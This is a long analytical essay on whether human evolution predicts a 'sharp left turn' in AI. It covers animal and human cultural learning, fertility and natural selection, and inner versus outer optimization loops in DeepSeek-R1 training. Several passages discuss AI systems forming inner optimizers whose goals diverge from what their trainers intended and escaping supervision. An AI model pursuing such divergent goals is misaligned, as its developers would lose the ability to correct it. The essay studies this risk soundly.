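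Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, put sugar water in a box with a rotating lid. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, and then push a red tab to turn the lid. No bee opened a box in the two colonies that had access to closed boxes for 36 hours over 12 days, or in a third that had access for 72 hours over 24 days. The experimenters managed to train demonstrators only by hiding a temporary reward under the blue tab and gradually removing it. Fifteen untrained bees then spent up to about 13 hours with a trained bee, and five learned to open the box without ever receiving a reward for the blue tab.

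All five had watched demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in a single movement. An observer following close behind would have made much the same movement and reached the sugar soon after the unrewarded push, so the bees may not have needed to imitate. The experiment also can't rule out that one bee in a million would solve the box unaided. Still, the bees learned from demonstrators a skill they had no realistic chance of discovering themselves.

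van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, placed a kind of vending machine in the enclosures of two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia, 66 chimpanzees in all. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put in the ball, and push the drawer back. About 75 balls lay around each machine. After three months, no chimpanzee had done this. The experimenters then trained one female in each group over eight days and held 39 two-hour sessions per group. Fourteen other chimpanzees learned the skill, all after seeing it done successfully at least nine times.

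A statistical analysis of which chimpanzees had watched which others supported social learning, but it couldn't establish whether they had copied actions or only learned which objects mattered. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools*, however, describes an experiment at the same sanctuary in which four chimpanzees failed to learn stone flaking under six different social learning conditions.

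Neither experiment tested whether animals would improve the skill and pass it on again. Wild bumblebees in temperate countries would have little chance to do so, because their colonies die out each year and leave young queens who may have learned very little from experienced workers. This resembles Pope's account of learning lost at death, except that the bees can learn a good deal from each other while the colony lasts.

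Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, compared human and animal cultures with other kinds of inheritance outside the genes. They concluded that neither accumulation over time nor accurate copying sets humans apart. A young leafcutter ant queen, for instance, takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus when she leaves to start a colony, and after millions of years the ants' fungus differs genetically from the wild kind. Such animal systems eventually stop accumulating changes, while human culture seems able to continue indefinitely.

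They suspect the difference lies in how people think about what they are doing. Morgan's example, in ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), is making breakfast for his sons. He has to fetch the bowls and pots, measure the ingredients and cook them to the right consistency, and each of these subgoals has its own steps. An animal that can't hold such nested plans in its head will run out of improvements it can think of, however well it copies others.

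This repairs Pope's first premise but somewhat weakens his conclusion. The repaired premise is that animal learning soon reaches a ceiling, which agrees with his later remark about songbirds. But if Morgan and Feldman are right about the reason, part of the human jump came from a change in how the brain handles plans, which is much closer to what Soares and Yudkowsky believe. Morgan and Feldman's explanation is still a hypothesis, and the evidence for a ceiling is better than the evidence for any particular explanation of it.

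### Kulveit's objection

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Pope in 2023 that animals have many ways besides genes to pass information to the next generation. A mother affects her young through hormones and conditions in the womb. Parents pass on helpful microbes and chemical marks that turn genes up or down. Young animals imitate their elders, and beavers inherit dams. Such channels evolve repeatedly because they are useful, so Kulveit found it odd that an enormous gain of this kind would have gone unused until humans came along.

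Kulveit was especially struck by mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another monkey perform it. They make up about a tenth of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain. He took this as evidence that monkeys already had a large capacity for learning by imitation. The evidence is weaker than he thinks, because monkeys are rather poor imitators despite having these neurons. The experiments on bees and chimpanzees, published a few months later, support the same point better. These animals were able to learn the trick from another animal, but had none to learn it from until the experimenters intervened.

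In Kulveit's alternative account, our ancestors already passed on about as much knowledge as was worthwhile, until something else changed and made it worthwhile to pass on more. His main candidate for that change is culture itself, acting as a new search process. Songs, techniques and stories compete for space in people's heads. If everyone who knows a song teaches it to 0.9 others on average before forgetting it, 100 singers dwindle to 35 after ten rounds. If everyone teaches it to 1.1 others, there are 259. Once some ideas sustain their own spread like this, a second kind of evolution is running on human brains. It works on many brains at once, changes faster than genes do, and continues when any one brain dies. Kulveit suggests that this search found fire, symbolic communication, and groups whose members specialise and trade.

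He illustrates the difference with a fantasy world in which an ancestral human who repeats one exact string of 128 bits casts a spell and gains a 50 per cent advantage in fitness. A bit is a choice between two options, so the string might be a sequence of 64 gestures with four possibilities for each. These people already have the capacity to learn and teach sequences of that length easily, but nothing happens for a hundred thousand years because nobody has made the right gestures in the right order.

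One day a woman in a population of 10,000 gets the spell right and teaches it to her children. Even if parents teach only their own children, the share of people who know it rises from one in 10,000 to 99 per cent in about 34 generations, or some 850 years. An archaeologist would see a long stagnation and then an explosion, although the brains before and after were the same.

If capacity is what people lack, progress tends to be smoother, because each slight improvement in memory lets children learn slightly more and selection can act on each small gain. The spell, by contrast, gives no benefit until all 128 bits are correct. Kulveit therefore thinks his story makes sudden jumps more likely than Pope's does.

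The numbers are too extreme to take literally, since no population would ever find the right one of about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible strings by luck. Real discoveries must be shorter or bring some benefit along the way, and either would make the jump less abrupt. But people do face milder versions of the problem. In an online experiment reported in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, none of the 195 people in the first generation found the best strategy, but once a machine had supplied it, participants could learn and preserve it. Solving that puzzle doesn't lead to further discoveries, though. To set off a lasting rise, the missing item would have to be something that helps people discover more, such as a way of naming things or a habit of testing them.

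One reader replied that the channels Kulveit lists are far weaker than speech. Chemical marks on genes can only adjust how much protein a cell makes. A dam changes where young beavers live without teaching them how to build one. Imitation conveys what to do but not why it works, so it is hard for the imitator to know what to change. The reader suggested that Pope's argument would survive if he claimed only that animals don't repeatedly improve what they have learned.

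That answers the complaint about the wording of the premise, but not Kulveit's question about why so large a gain was still available. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, an introduction to a collection of research papers, mentions one that starts from the same puzzle and proposes several barriers to accumulation. One plausible barrier is that the ability to learn a great deal is of little use when nobody knows much, and people can't come to know much without that ability. Selection can't act on a benefit that appears only once people have both. Together with Christiano's point that teaching mostly benefits others, this makes a large unused gain less suspicious than Kulveit makes it sound. But this barrier is itself a threshold, and Pope's arithmetic about the speed of learning doesn't explain how our ancestors crossed it.

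Kulveit concludes that nobody understands how culture arose well enough for Pope to rule out evolution as a guide to AI. If anything, he thinks the possibility that culture began as a new search process should make people expect more discontinuities. Pope's argument still has some support despite this uncertainty, because cumulative culture remains the best explanation of how human abilities became so broad. But the evidence does not show what started cumulative culture, and the size and abruptness of the jump depend on the cause.

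### Brains, fire, language and cooperation

Other candidates that might have started the process include bigger brains and fire. A certain brain size may have been necessary, but it can't have been sufficient, because Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours and never built cities. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, dates possible use of fire to between 1.5 and 1 million years ago and considers it certain by 780,000 years ago, well before the rapid rise in the complexity of stone tools. Cooking makes food softer and easier to digest, which may have freed energy for a larger brain. But hominins had to learn to keep a fire going and teach others, so their use of fire was partly a product of culture.

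Language would have made almost every step easier, particularly teaching about things out of sight. But speech leaves no fossils, so nobody knows whether it came early enough to start cumulative culture or developed alongside it. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, emphasise social life instead. In their account, our ancestors began to live like present-day hunter-gatherers, with unrelated people in the same camp and frequent movement between camps. Ideas could then spread much further than in a closed troop of apes, and people benefited from teaching, specialising and combining what different groups knew.

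There may be no single cause. Key describes a loop in which a useful tool favours bodies that handle it better, and those bodies make better tools possible. For example, modern humans have a small projection on a bone in the middle of the palm that steadies the hand under load. The oldest known example is 1.42 million years old, while large hand-axes appeared roughly 1.8 million years ago. The projection may have evolved earlier than that and made the hand-axes possible, or the hand-axes may have come first and favoured the projection. Key calls this a chicken-and-egg problem and expects it to be hard to resolve.

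The same difficulty applies to the brain. Kulveit notes that human genes have been changing for roughly ten thousand generations in a world already altered by culture. Children today absorb far more from adults than young chimpanzees do, but this may be a result of cumulative culture, so it is little evidence of what started it. He draws a comparison with chihuahuas, whose great difference from wolves doesn't show that their ancestors had a latent harmlessness.

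Pope's argument depends largely on how long the feedback loop between genes and culture lasted. If it lasted hundreds of thousands of years, both contributed to the jump, and better brains could account for a considerable share of it.

### Later jumps

Farming began about 12,000 years ago and modern science about 400 years ago. If cumulative culture is 600,000 years old, people had it for 98 per cent of that time before farming began, so it can't by itself explain why progress sped up when it did.

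Steady growth does deserve some of the credit. If knowledge doubled every 50,000 years, half of it would always date from the latest 50,000 years, and people would always feel that progress had only just taken off. But the rate itself seems to have risen. *Complexity and technological evolution* mentions a count of outstanding contributions in eleven academic fields, whose number began to climb with the scientific revolution. (The paper itself warns that more contributions don't prove greater complexity.)

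A reader of Pope's post made this objection and thought it mattered for AI. Following Henrich, the reader argued that much traditional knowledge works although nobody understands why, while science needs at least some people who understand deeply what they are doing. The reader suggested that learners above a certain level of understanding might be able to judge what is worth learning and build one insight on another without accumulating errors. A small increase in ability near that level would then greatly increase what a learner eventually achieves. Another reader doubted that this could lead to a superhuman jump, since moderately clever people who grasp scientific reasoning already use it quite well.

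Derex (2021), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, offers a less psychological explanation. He distinguishes between refining techniques that use familiar natural phenomena and discovering new phenomena to use. Generations of bow makers can improve the bow, but only as far as wood and string allow. People who learn to use explosions can start developing guns and, later, engines. He credits the unparalleled diversity of human culture to discoveries of new phenomena, which are likely to come in bursts because one new phenomenon can make many techniques possible.

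Pope could accept all this and point out that farming and science spread far too quickly for genes to have driven them, which supports his view that culture was the main cause of the jump in capability. He could add that farming fed more people, who had more ideas, and that writing and printing helped people retain more knowledge. But then his explanation covers a series of accelerations with different causes, and only the earliest could have come from people starting to pass on what they learned before they died. When printing reached Europe in the fifteenth century, people had been building on inherited knowledge for hundreds of thousands of years, and cheaper copying still made a great difference within a few generations.

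## Whether natural selection was too slow to correct human behaviour

Human drives hadn't adapted to contraceptives when people started using them. The usual explanation is that culture changed people's lives faster than natural selection could adjust what they wanted.

That explanation depends on the *feedback lag*, the time between a change in behaviour and the outer loop's correction of it. A child who touches a hot stove gets feedback within a second. Natural selection acts only through how many children survive, so its feedback takes at least one generation, and a large correction usually takes many generations.

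### How quickly selection responds

Animal breeders predict the effect of selection with a short formula, the *breeder's equation*:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is how far the parents' average for a trait differs from the average of their whole generation, counting each parent once for every child. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences of the kind parents pass on. R is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

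Suppose a questionnaire could measure the desire for children. People with a stronger desire have slightly more children, so the parents' average is 0.1 standard deviations above their generation's. (About two thirds of people usually fall within one standard deviation of the average.) If heritability is 0.2, the next generation's average rises by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 standard deviations. At that rate, the average takes 50 generations, or about 1,250 years, to rise by one standard deviation. The average person would then want children more strongly than five sixths of people did at the start.

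The result depends heavily on the two inputs. With a heritability of 0.4 and a selection differential of 0.5, the same shift takes five generations, or 125 years. Selection can therefore correct a disastrous habit much faster than a mildly harmful one. The calculation also assumes that both inputs stay constant, which is unlikely over 1,250 years of cultural change. A new way of life might reverse the direction of selection before the average has moved far.

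### How quickly culture changes

Pope's estimate that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes relies on a count of brain updates. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) uses more concrete measurements, comparing 573 rates of change in the dimensions of archaeological artefacts, such as the length of stone points and the thickness of pots, with 503 rates of change in animals' bodies.

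Such rates depend on the length of time between measurements. If a finch population's beaks grow deeper in droughts and shallower in wet years, they change fast from year to year but hardly at all over a century. Perreault therefore compared artefacts and animals over equal intervals. Over one year, artefacts changed about 1.5 times as fast as animals. Over 1,000 years, they changed 5.7 times as fast. A typical artefact dimension changed by about 42 per cent in that time, and a typical animal dimension by 6 per cent.

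The real gap between cultural and biological rates of change is probably wider than the measured one. When pots change abruptly, archaeologists often can't tell whether the villagers changed their methods or newcomers replaced the villagers, so the fastest cultural changes tend to be missing from the data. Some of the biological rates also come from animals that live for only months, which can evolve much faster than humans. When Perreault measured change per generation, counting a human generation as twenty years, culture changed faster over every interval.

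Perreault's figure of 5.7 is still far below Pope's 100,000, but the two measure different things. Perreault's method records a change if hunters lengthen their arrowheads by a tenth, but not if they replace bows with rifles, because the two have no common measurement to compare. Pope's figure includes brain updates that may never affect behaviour. Perreault's data therefore neither support nor refute Pope's ratio.

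Different parts of culture change at different speeds. Perreault mentions that Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years. Farming and urban life took thousands of years to spread, while new electronic gadgets take months, according to *Schrödinger's What is Life?*, a paper on complexity and cities. According to *Evolution of cultural traits occurs at similar relative rates*, the relative speeds of different traits are much the same across world regions, so some parts of culture may be slow to change nearly everywhere. The break from fitness depends on how fast culture changed the habits that affect how many descendants people leave. Dairying and family size are two such habits, and selection has responded to them very differently so far.

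### Milk

Young mammals make lactase, an enzyme that digests the sugar in milk, and most stop making it after weaning. Humans did the same before they kept livestock. By about 9,000 years ago people in the Near East were milking animals, and fresh milk would have given many adults cramps and diarrhoea.

Genetic variants that keep lactase production going into adulthood arose separately in Europe, East Africa and Arabia, and later became common there. About a third of the world's adults now have this trait, called *lactase persistence*. The European variant was still rare 5,000 years ago, thousands of years after dairying began.

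A delay that long is about what one would expect. Suppose one person in 1,000 carries the variant and carriers raise 4 per cent more surviving children than other people, which would be a large advantage for a single human gene. In the simplest model, carriers make up half the population after about 176 generations, or 4,400 years.

Selection did catch up with milk drinking, but adults kept the new habit and evolved the ability to digest milk. People had meanwhile found a much faster cultural remedy in cheese and yoghurt, which contain less lactose than fresh milk. Adapting to milk was also genetically simple, because a single change in DNA was enough, whereas many genes probably each have a slight effect on how much a person wants children.

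### The fall in fertility

According to *The Global Decline in Human Fertility*, women could have five to seven children for much of human history, which roughly made up for infant deaths. As societies grew richer, births fell below the replacement level, about 2.1 children per woman, within one or two generations. In the worked example above, two generations of selection would have shifted the desire for children by 0.04 standard deviations.

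Some researchers have suggested that having fewer children might increase long-term fitness. Parents with two children can give each more schooling and a larger inheritance, and if this advantage lasts, they might eventually have more descendants than poorer parents with six. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) tested this on 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and all their registered descendants up to 2009.

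People from smaller families got better marks at school, went to university more often and earned more. Most of these advantages reached their children and grandchildren, and they were greatest in families that were already well off. But these advantages didn't lead to more descendants in the long run.

The researchers estimated each person's fitness by taking the number of further children each living descendant could expect, multiplying it by the descendant's relatedness to that person, and adding up the results. A grandchild who could expect two more children, for example, added 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. Estimated fitness rose in an almost straight line with the number of children a person had, with no sign of levelling off in the largest families. People had 1.7 children on average, far fewer than would have produced the most descendants.

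The study covers one generation in one part of a country with a generous welfare state, where nearly all children survive. A small family might increase fitness more where poor children often die. Goodman and colleagues also had no genetic data. Still, shorter studies in other rich populations had found similar results, so small families probably do reduce fitness in such populations.

Goodman and colleagues favour the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan's proposal that selection gave people a drive for wealth and status because, until recently, richer and higher-status people raised more surviving children. In a modern economy, parents can spend almost without limit on giving a child an advantage, but the child needs hardly any of that spending to survive and have children. A couple who stop at one child to pay for a good school are following the same drive that once helped their ancestors leave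 more descendants.

Other researchers put more weight on what people learn from one another. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, reviews their models and divides the process into the origin, spread and persistence of small families. One model of the origin, by Boyd and Richerson, starts from competition for prestigious positions. Most people can become parents, but few can become chief executives, and those who do may have put off having children to get the job. Successful people are also conspicuous, so others copy them. A childless teacher with 25 new pupils a year can influence 1,000 children over a forty-year career, compared with seven for a mother raising seven children.

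In such models, how fast a custom spreads depends on whom people learn it from. Customs that children learn only from their parents spread about as slowly as genes, and those that reduce the number of children tend to die out. Customs that people learn from friends, teachers and strangers can spread within a generation. Colleran describes one model in which a preference for contraception takes over a population despite strong selection against it, provided that people learn enough from their peers and don't conform too closely to the old norm. Old Order Anabaptists in the United States, who live in fairly closed communities, still have large families.

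Many of these models assume that high-status people already have fewer children, so they don't explain how the process started. Colleran also notes that cultural and economic explanations often predict the same behaviour, so it is hard to tell which is right.

The same review complicates Soares's example of contraception. Withdrawal, which requires no technology, was crucial to many declines in fertility, and in sub-Saharan Africa women who use contraceptives often have more children than those who don't. Better contraceptives made it easier to have a small family, but people also had to want one, and this seems to have depended on schools, paid work and the example of others.

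### Whether fertility will recover

Selection may respond to low fertility much faster than the 50-generation example suggests. The trait is the number of children itself, so the selection differential is very large. Its heritability also seems to have risen. Genetic differences in how much people wanted children had little effect on family size when nearly everyone had as many as they could, but began to affect it once people could choose.

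Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, cite Danish twin studies in which the heritability of fertility was close to zero before fertility declined and rose to as much as 0.4 or 0.5 during the decline. Estimates for modern populations mostly lie between 0.2 and 0.4. *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* reports a similar pattern, with higher heritability in decades when people had fewer children. But its estimates are twice the correlation between relatives, which can't separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing.

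The United Nations' population forecasts assumed that fertility in countries with low birth rates would settle around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced that assumption with the breeder's equation. Children are more likely to come from large families than from small ones. If one woman has four children and another has none, the women average two, but every child comes from a family of four. Under the distribution of family sizes that Collins and Page assume, the average child's family always has one more child than the average woman has.

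The selection differential is therefore one child. With a heritability of 0.3, fertility rises by 0.3 children per generation. A country with 1.5 children per woman would return to 2.1 after two generations, or about sixty years. In the full forecast, world fertility at the end of this century is 2.21 instead of 1.82. The Institute for Family Studies' *Will evolution undo the demographic transition* calls such a recovery highly plausible but warns that the forecast rests on strong assumptions.

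*Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites a heritability estimate of only about 0.15, from a study of the intervals between births. That would double the recovery time from 60 to 120 years, which is still faster than lactase persistence spread.

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) make a more serious objection in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*. They point out that Collins and Page's model implies that fertility in rich countries should always be rising, but it hasn't been over the past half-century. Groups with large families are also having fewer children than before. Births fell in all but two of the 48 mostly poorer countries they examined, and in each of 16 groups of Indian women defined by region, religion, schooling and urban or rural residence.

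They also show that a population can fail to grow even when some of its members have large families and their children tend to do the same. In their example, mothers of large families have 1.2 daughters on average, and 80 per cent of these daughters have large families too, so 1,000 such mothers are replaced by only 960. Other mothers average 0.33 daughters, and a quarter of these switch to large families, too few to make up the loss. In the long run the population shrinks by about 1.3 per cent per generation.

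If genes affect how readily children leave their parents' way of life, selection should gradually favour those who stay. Arenberg and colleagues may therefore have found reasons for a longer lag rather than a permanent decline. But culture can also keep changing. Colleran describes a model by Martin Kolk and colleagues in which high fertility eventually returns unless people keep inventing new ways of life that go with small families. As long as they do, selection is responding to conditions that have already changed. The length of the delay also matters, because in the scenarios of *Long-term population projections* the size at which world population levels off depends heavily on when fertility starts to recover.

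### Have humans left fitness behind?

Soares thinks humans have clearly departed from fitness, and Pope agrees. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, a version of his argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, Pope calls the mismatch between human values and genetic fitness "near-total", but he denies that it tells us much about AI.

Byrnes describes the opposing view in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment* and Katja Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* both argue that humans have done fairly well by the standard of evolutionary fitness. People haven't died out, and most still want children, even if many have fewer than they could. Their descendants might settle other planets. There are about eight billion humans and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, which counts against the claim that humans have abandoned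 reproduction.

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala rejects the idea of a departure for a different reason. Biologists use fitness to describe which genes are spreading, but selection never gave people the goal of spreading their genes. It gave them a taste for sweet food, a sex drive and many other drives, which they still have and act on.

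The two sides often mean different things by fitness. Population counts measure the success of a species, whereas inclusive fitness compares individuals within it. If every family doubled in size, the population would grow rapidly, but no gene variant would become more common relative to the others. Much of the growth to eight billion people also came from medicine and farming, which cut deaths while birth rates were still high. This growth shows that human abilities served reproduction very well for a long time, and it is compatible with a recent change in behaviour.

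The Swedish data support Soares on individual conduct. People in Sweden could have left far more descendants than they did, and the country was rich enough to keep the children alive. Byrnes adds that people who really wanted to spread their genes would offer their life savings to become sperm donors.

Sotala has the better argument about motives. If no ancestor ever had fitness as a goal, people can't have abandoned it, and Soares's thought experiments about what people value show only that people still lack that goal. That leaves the fairly modest claim that, in rich societies, drives that used to lead to many surviving children now lead to far fewer than people could raise. This break between behaviour and fitness is real but recent, and humanity has so far survived it easily.

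### Speed and poor proxies

One way to see whether speed caused the break is to hold the amount of change fixed and vary its pace. Suppose that, without selection, new ways of life would shift people's conduct five standard deviations away from what serves their fitness, and that selection closes 2 per cent of the existing gap each generation. If the change takes 10 generations, or 250 years, the gap at the end is about 4.6 standard deviations. If it takes 1,000 generations, or 25,000 years, the gap never exceeds 0.25, because selection removes each small shift before many more accumulate.

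The same pace of change would have affected people differently if their drives had tracked fitness more closely. People who wanted as many healthy descendants as possible, and who adjusted their plans when conditions changed, would still act in ways that served their fitness even if schools and cities changed their lives as fast as they changed ours. If the contraceptive pill reached them within ten years, they would use it only to space births when that helped their children survive.

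Most drives would fall between these extremes. The table gives the final gap, in standard deviations, when people's drives mislead them in response to all, a tenth or none of the change.

| Share of the change that leads people astray | Change over 10 generations | Change over 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.6 | 0.25 |
| One tenth | 0.46 | 0.025 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, and real selection wouldn't close the same percentage of the gap every time. But the example shows that rapid change and poor proxies, both of which humans had, multiply each other's effects. Rapid change does no harm to fitness if people's drives suit the new conditions, and poor proxies do little harm if conditions change slowly enough.

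This weakens Pope's ratio as an explanation of the break, because the ratio measures how fast a culture learns but not whether its new habits leave people with fewer descendants. Culture is unusual, though, because it can keep changing conditions.

Even if culture had changed slowly enough for natural selection to keep up, people would not have acquired fitness as a goal. Over 25,000 years of contraception, selection might have produced a much stronger desire to hold a baby, or a disgust at pills. Either would keep births up while people still cared nothing for their genes. If someone then built a convincing robot baby, people might satisfy that desire without having children, which would again lower their fitness.

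In his reply to Pope, Mowshowitz also observed that selection constrained culture better when culture changed slowly, and gave monastic forms of Christianity as an example. Monks and nuns have no children, so monasteries depend on recruits from other people's families. If a tenth of each generation takes vows, the remaining couples need an average of about 2.2 surviving children to keep the population steady, and if 60 per cent did, they would need five. Monastic life could therefore last for many centuries only if a minority chose it.

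The constraint in this example comes mostly from a shortage of recruits, and it can act much faster than genetic change. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect in the United States, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful today, and this decline didn't require a gene for disliking celibacy to spread. The modern norm of small families is harder to limit in this way, because schools, films and phones can spread it to most of the world at once, whereas a single order has a limited supply of novices.

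Competition between cultures can also provide fast feedback in the other direction. If a sect starts as one person in 1,000 and doubles every generation while the rest of the population stays the same size, it makes up half the population in about ten generations, or 250 years. This assumes that all its children remain members. If a fifth of them leave each generation, it takes about fifteen generations. Both are far quicker than the 4,400 years in the lactase example. The sect's customs spread along with its children, so its members' genes needn't change.

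But cultures also compete for money, workers and admiration, and small families may help them do so. Colleran describes the view that low fertility can benefit a group even though it reduces its members' fitness. Suppose one town has two children per family and good schools, while its neighbour has six per family and little work. Young people from the second town move to the first, find jobs and have two children. The first town grows and other towns copy it, so the faster feedback moves people further from genetic fitness.

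## Inner and outer loops in AI training, compared by numbers

Pope's fourth premise is that AI training has no counterpart to the human combination of a slow outer loop and a fast inner loop whose results are repeatedly lost. AI companies publish enough about their methods to check this roughly, but the result depends on which parts of AI development are compared to natural selection and to a lifetime of learning.

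### What corresponds to what

Soares compares natural selection to gradient descent. In this comparison, a gradient update is like a generation, and what a model works out while it runs is like learning within a lifetime.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes instead compares the genome to the code programmers write, and a lifetime to a whole training run. A program that learns to play Pac-Man starts with random weights and a learning rule, much as a baby starts with a brain that can learn, and the trained program corresponds to an adult. Natural selection has hardly any counterpart in this comparison; the closest is programmers revising their code, perhaps with an automatic search over a few settings. Pope relies on the same comparison when he calls people today a fresh training run.

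| Human evolution | Soares's comparison | Byrnes's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient updates | Programmers revising the code |
| Learning in one lifetime | What a model works out while it runs | One training run |
| Death of the learner | The end of a conversation or task | Replacement by a model trained from scratch |

The fourth premise holds under Soares's comparison as long as nothing a model learns while running can build up outside its weights. It is harder to defend under Byrnes's comparison, because a developer who trains every model from scratch throws away a lifetime of learning each time, as happens to the animals in Pope's own account. Pope then has to show that little of value is lost.

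Byrnes prefers his comparison mainly for a practical reason. To imitate evolution, developers would have to start a learner with a blank memory, wait until it had learned about as much as an adult, make one change and start again. Byrnes expects each attempt to take at least weeks or months. At one a month, ten years would allow 120 attempts, far too few for a blind search to design a learning method. Developers would instead look at what went wrong and think about how to fix it, which natural selection can't do.

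He allows that the comparison with evolution could hold in one case, if gradient descent produces a model that already knows a great deal and can keep expanding its knowledge by itself, with its weights fixed. In 2021 he thought this unlikely, partly because a model that already knows the contents of a biology textbook gets little practice at learning from it. Models that reason at length have since made this possibility more important.

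Byrnes's comparison doesn't refute the goal claim. Someone can reject natural selection as a model of AI training and still worry that carefully chosen rewards will lead to unexpected goals. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes imagines a demigod called Ev, representing AI programmers, who designed the human brain 100,000 years ago. Ev wanted people to spread their genes, so she gave them a liking for sweet food, an aversion to pain and other sensible drives. She tested the design in Africa, left it running, and came back in 2025 to find ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. Although she had designed them intelligently, people surprised her because their ability to learn let them create conditions she had never tested.

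### Pope's conditions for a repeat

Pope lists three conditions that a developer would have to meet to repeat the human jump for the same reasons:

1. The developer deliberately creates an *inner optimizer*, a process inside the system that searches for ways to meet an objective of its own, and leaves human values out of that objective.
2. The inner optimizer gets about a billion times as much optimization power as the outer loop.
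3. It runs freely, without supervision, limits or intervention from the outer loop.

The list describes the human brain. The brain's reward circuitry doesn't explicitly reward genetic fitness, and the brain updates about a billion times for each step of natural selection. Natural selection doesn't stop a teenager from learning something that will leave him childless. Pope thinks a developer would be foolish to copy this arrangement even if capability were the only aim, because dividing computing power so unevenly is wasteful.

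Mowshowitz disputed every item. He wrote that an inner optimizer matters whether or not anyone created it deliberately, and that GPT-4 might already simulate some to predict what people will do. He thought it mattered little whether the objective mentions human values, since nobody knows how to specify them and the system's real target would probably differ anyway. He called the factor of a billion arbitrary, because an inner optimizer only has to be better than the outer loop at the things that matter. He also argued that an outer loop can supervise constantly and still fail. Natural selection, for example, has never stopped acting on culture but has failed to control it.

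Pope and Mowshowitz are partly addressing different questions, since Pope describes what would repeat the human case and Mowshowitz describes what would be dangerous. Mowshowitz has the better argument about the number, because culture would have been far faster than selection even at 120 to one. But the ratio affects how large and sudden a leap could be, so it is worth calculating.

### Counting the steps

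*Pretraining* is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The text comes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by Daya Guo and colleagues at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes V3-Base, a model the company pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

Suppose such a model reads passages of 4,000 tokens and each gradient update pools 12,500 passages, or 50 million tokens. The whole run takes 296,000 updates. Within a passage, the model can use earlier sentences to predict later ones. This inner loop lasts at most 4,000 steps before the model moves on to an unrelated passage. By Pope's count, a brain makes 1.2 billion updates in a generation.

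Inner loops become much longer in *reinforcement learning*, a later stage in which the model tries tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. DeepSeek trained a version of V3-Base called R1-Zero to write out its reasoning before answering questions in mathematics, coding and logic. For each update it attempted 32 questions 16 times each, which makes 512 answers. DeepSeek limited each answer to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 updates and to 65,536 after that. At the higher limit, one update therefore covers up to

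512 × 65,536 ≈ 33.6 million tokens.

This is only 36 times less than Pope's figure of 1.2 billion, but the comparison is unfair because his figure is for a single brain, while these tokens are spread across 512 separate answers that can't build on one another. A brain makes about 18,000 times as many updates as the longest possible answer has steps. A population of 10,000 people makes 12 trillion updates per generation, about 360,000 times the number of tokens in the 512 answers.

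R1-Zero generated 8,192 answers at a time, which DeepSeek then split into 16 groups for 16 successive updates. The weights could therefore stay fixed while R1-Zero generated up to 537 million tokens, nearly half of Pope's figure.

| What counts as the inner loop | Most steps | How many times fewer than 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One passage in pretraining (assumed length) | 4,000 | 300,000 |
| One R1-Zero answer, lower limit | 32,768 | 37,000 |
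| One R1-Zero answer, higher limit | 65,536 | 18,000 |
| All answers behind one R1-Zero update | 33.6 million | 36 |
| All answers that R1-Zero wrote before its weights changed | 537 million | 2.2 |

Real answers are usually shorter than the limit. A later version of R1 averages 23,000 tokens per question on AIME, an American mathematics competition, according to NVIDIA. But the limits have been rising. Microsoft AI (2026) gives MAI-Thinking-1 a maximum context of 256,000 tokens, which covers what the model reads as well as what it writes. That limit would still have to grow about 4,700 times, or double roughly twelve more times, to reach 1.2 billion. At 100 tokens per second, a run of 1.2 billion tokens would take 139 days, and the developer would have to wait until the end to score it.

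Tokens are not a good measure of resources either. By the usual estimate, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per weight to write a token and about six to train on it. DeepSeek trained on each of R1-Zero's answers once, so the outer loop used roughly three times as much arithmetic as the inner loop. Pope predicted in 2023 that inner loops would not come to use several orders of magnitude more resources than outer ones, and by this measure R1-Zero fits his prediction. He also suggests a stricter test, looking for a part of the system that updates its parameters about a billion times as often as the outer loop does. R1-Zero has no such part, because its weights don't change while it writes.

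### Scored and then discarded

If DeepSeek had let every answer run to 1.2 billion tokens, the ratio would have matched Pope's figure for a brain, but this alone wouldn't have started a leap. DeepSeek would still have scored the answers, adjusted the weights and deleted the text, so the next answer would have begun without it. Badgers have presumably always had a ratio of that order without making such a leap.

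What survives the deletion depends on how the update works. DeepSeek compares the 16 answers to the same question and gives each an *advantage*, A, based on its reward, r:

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

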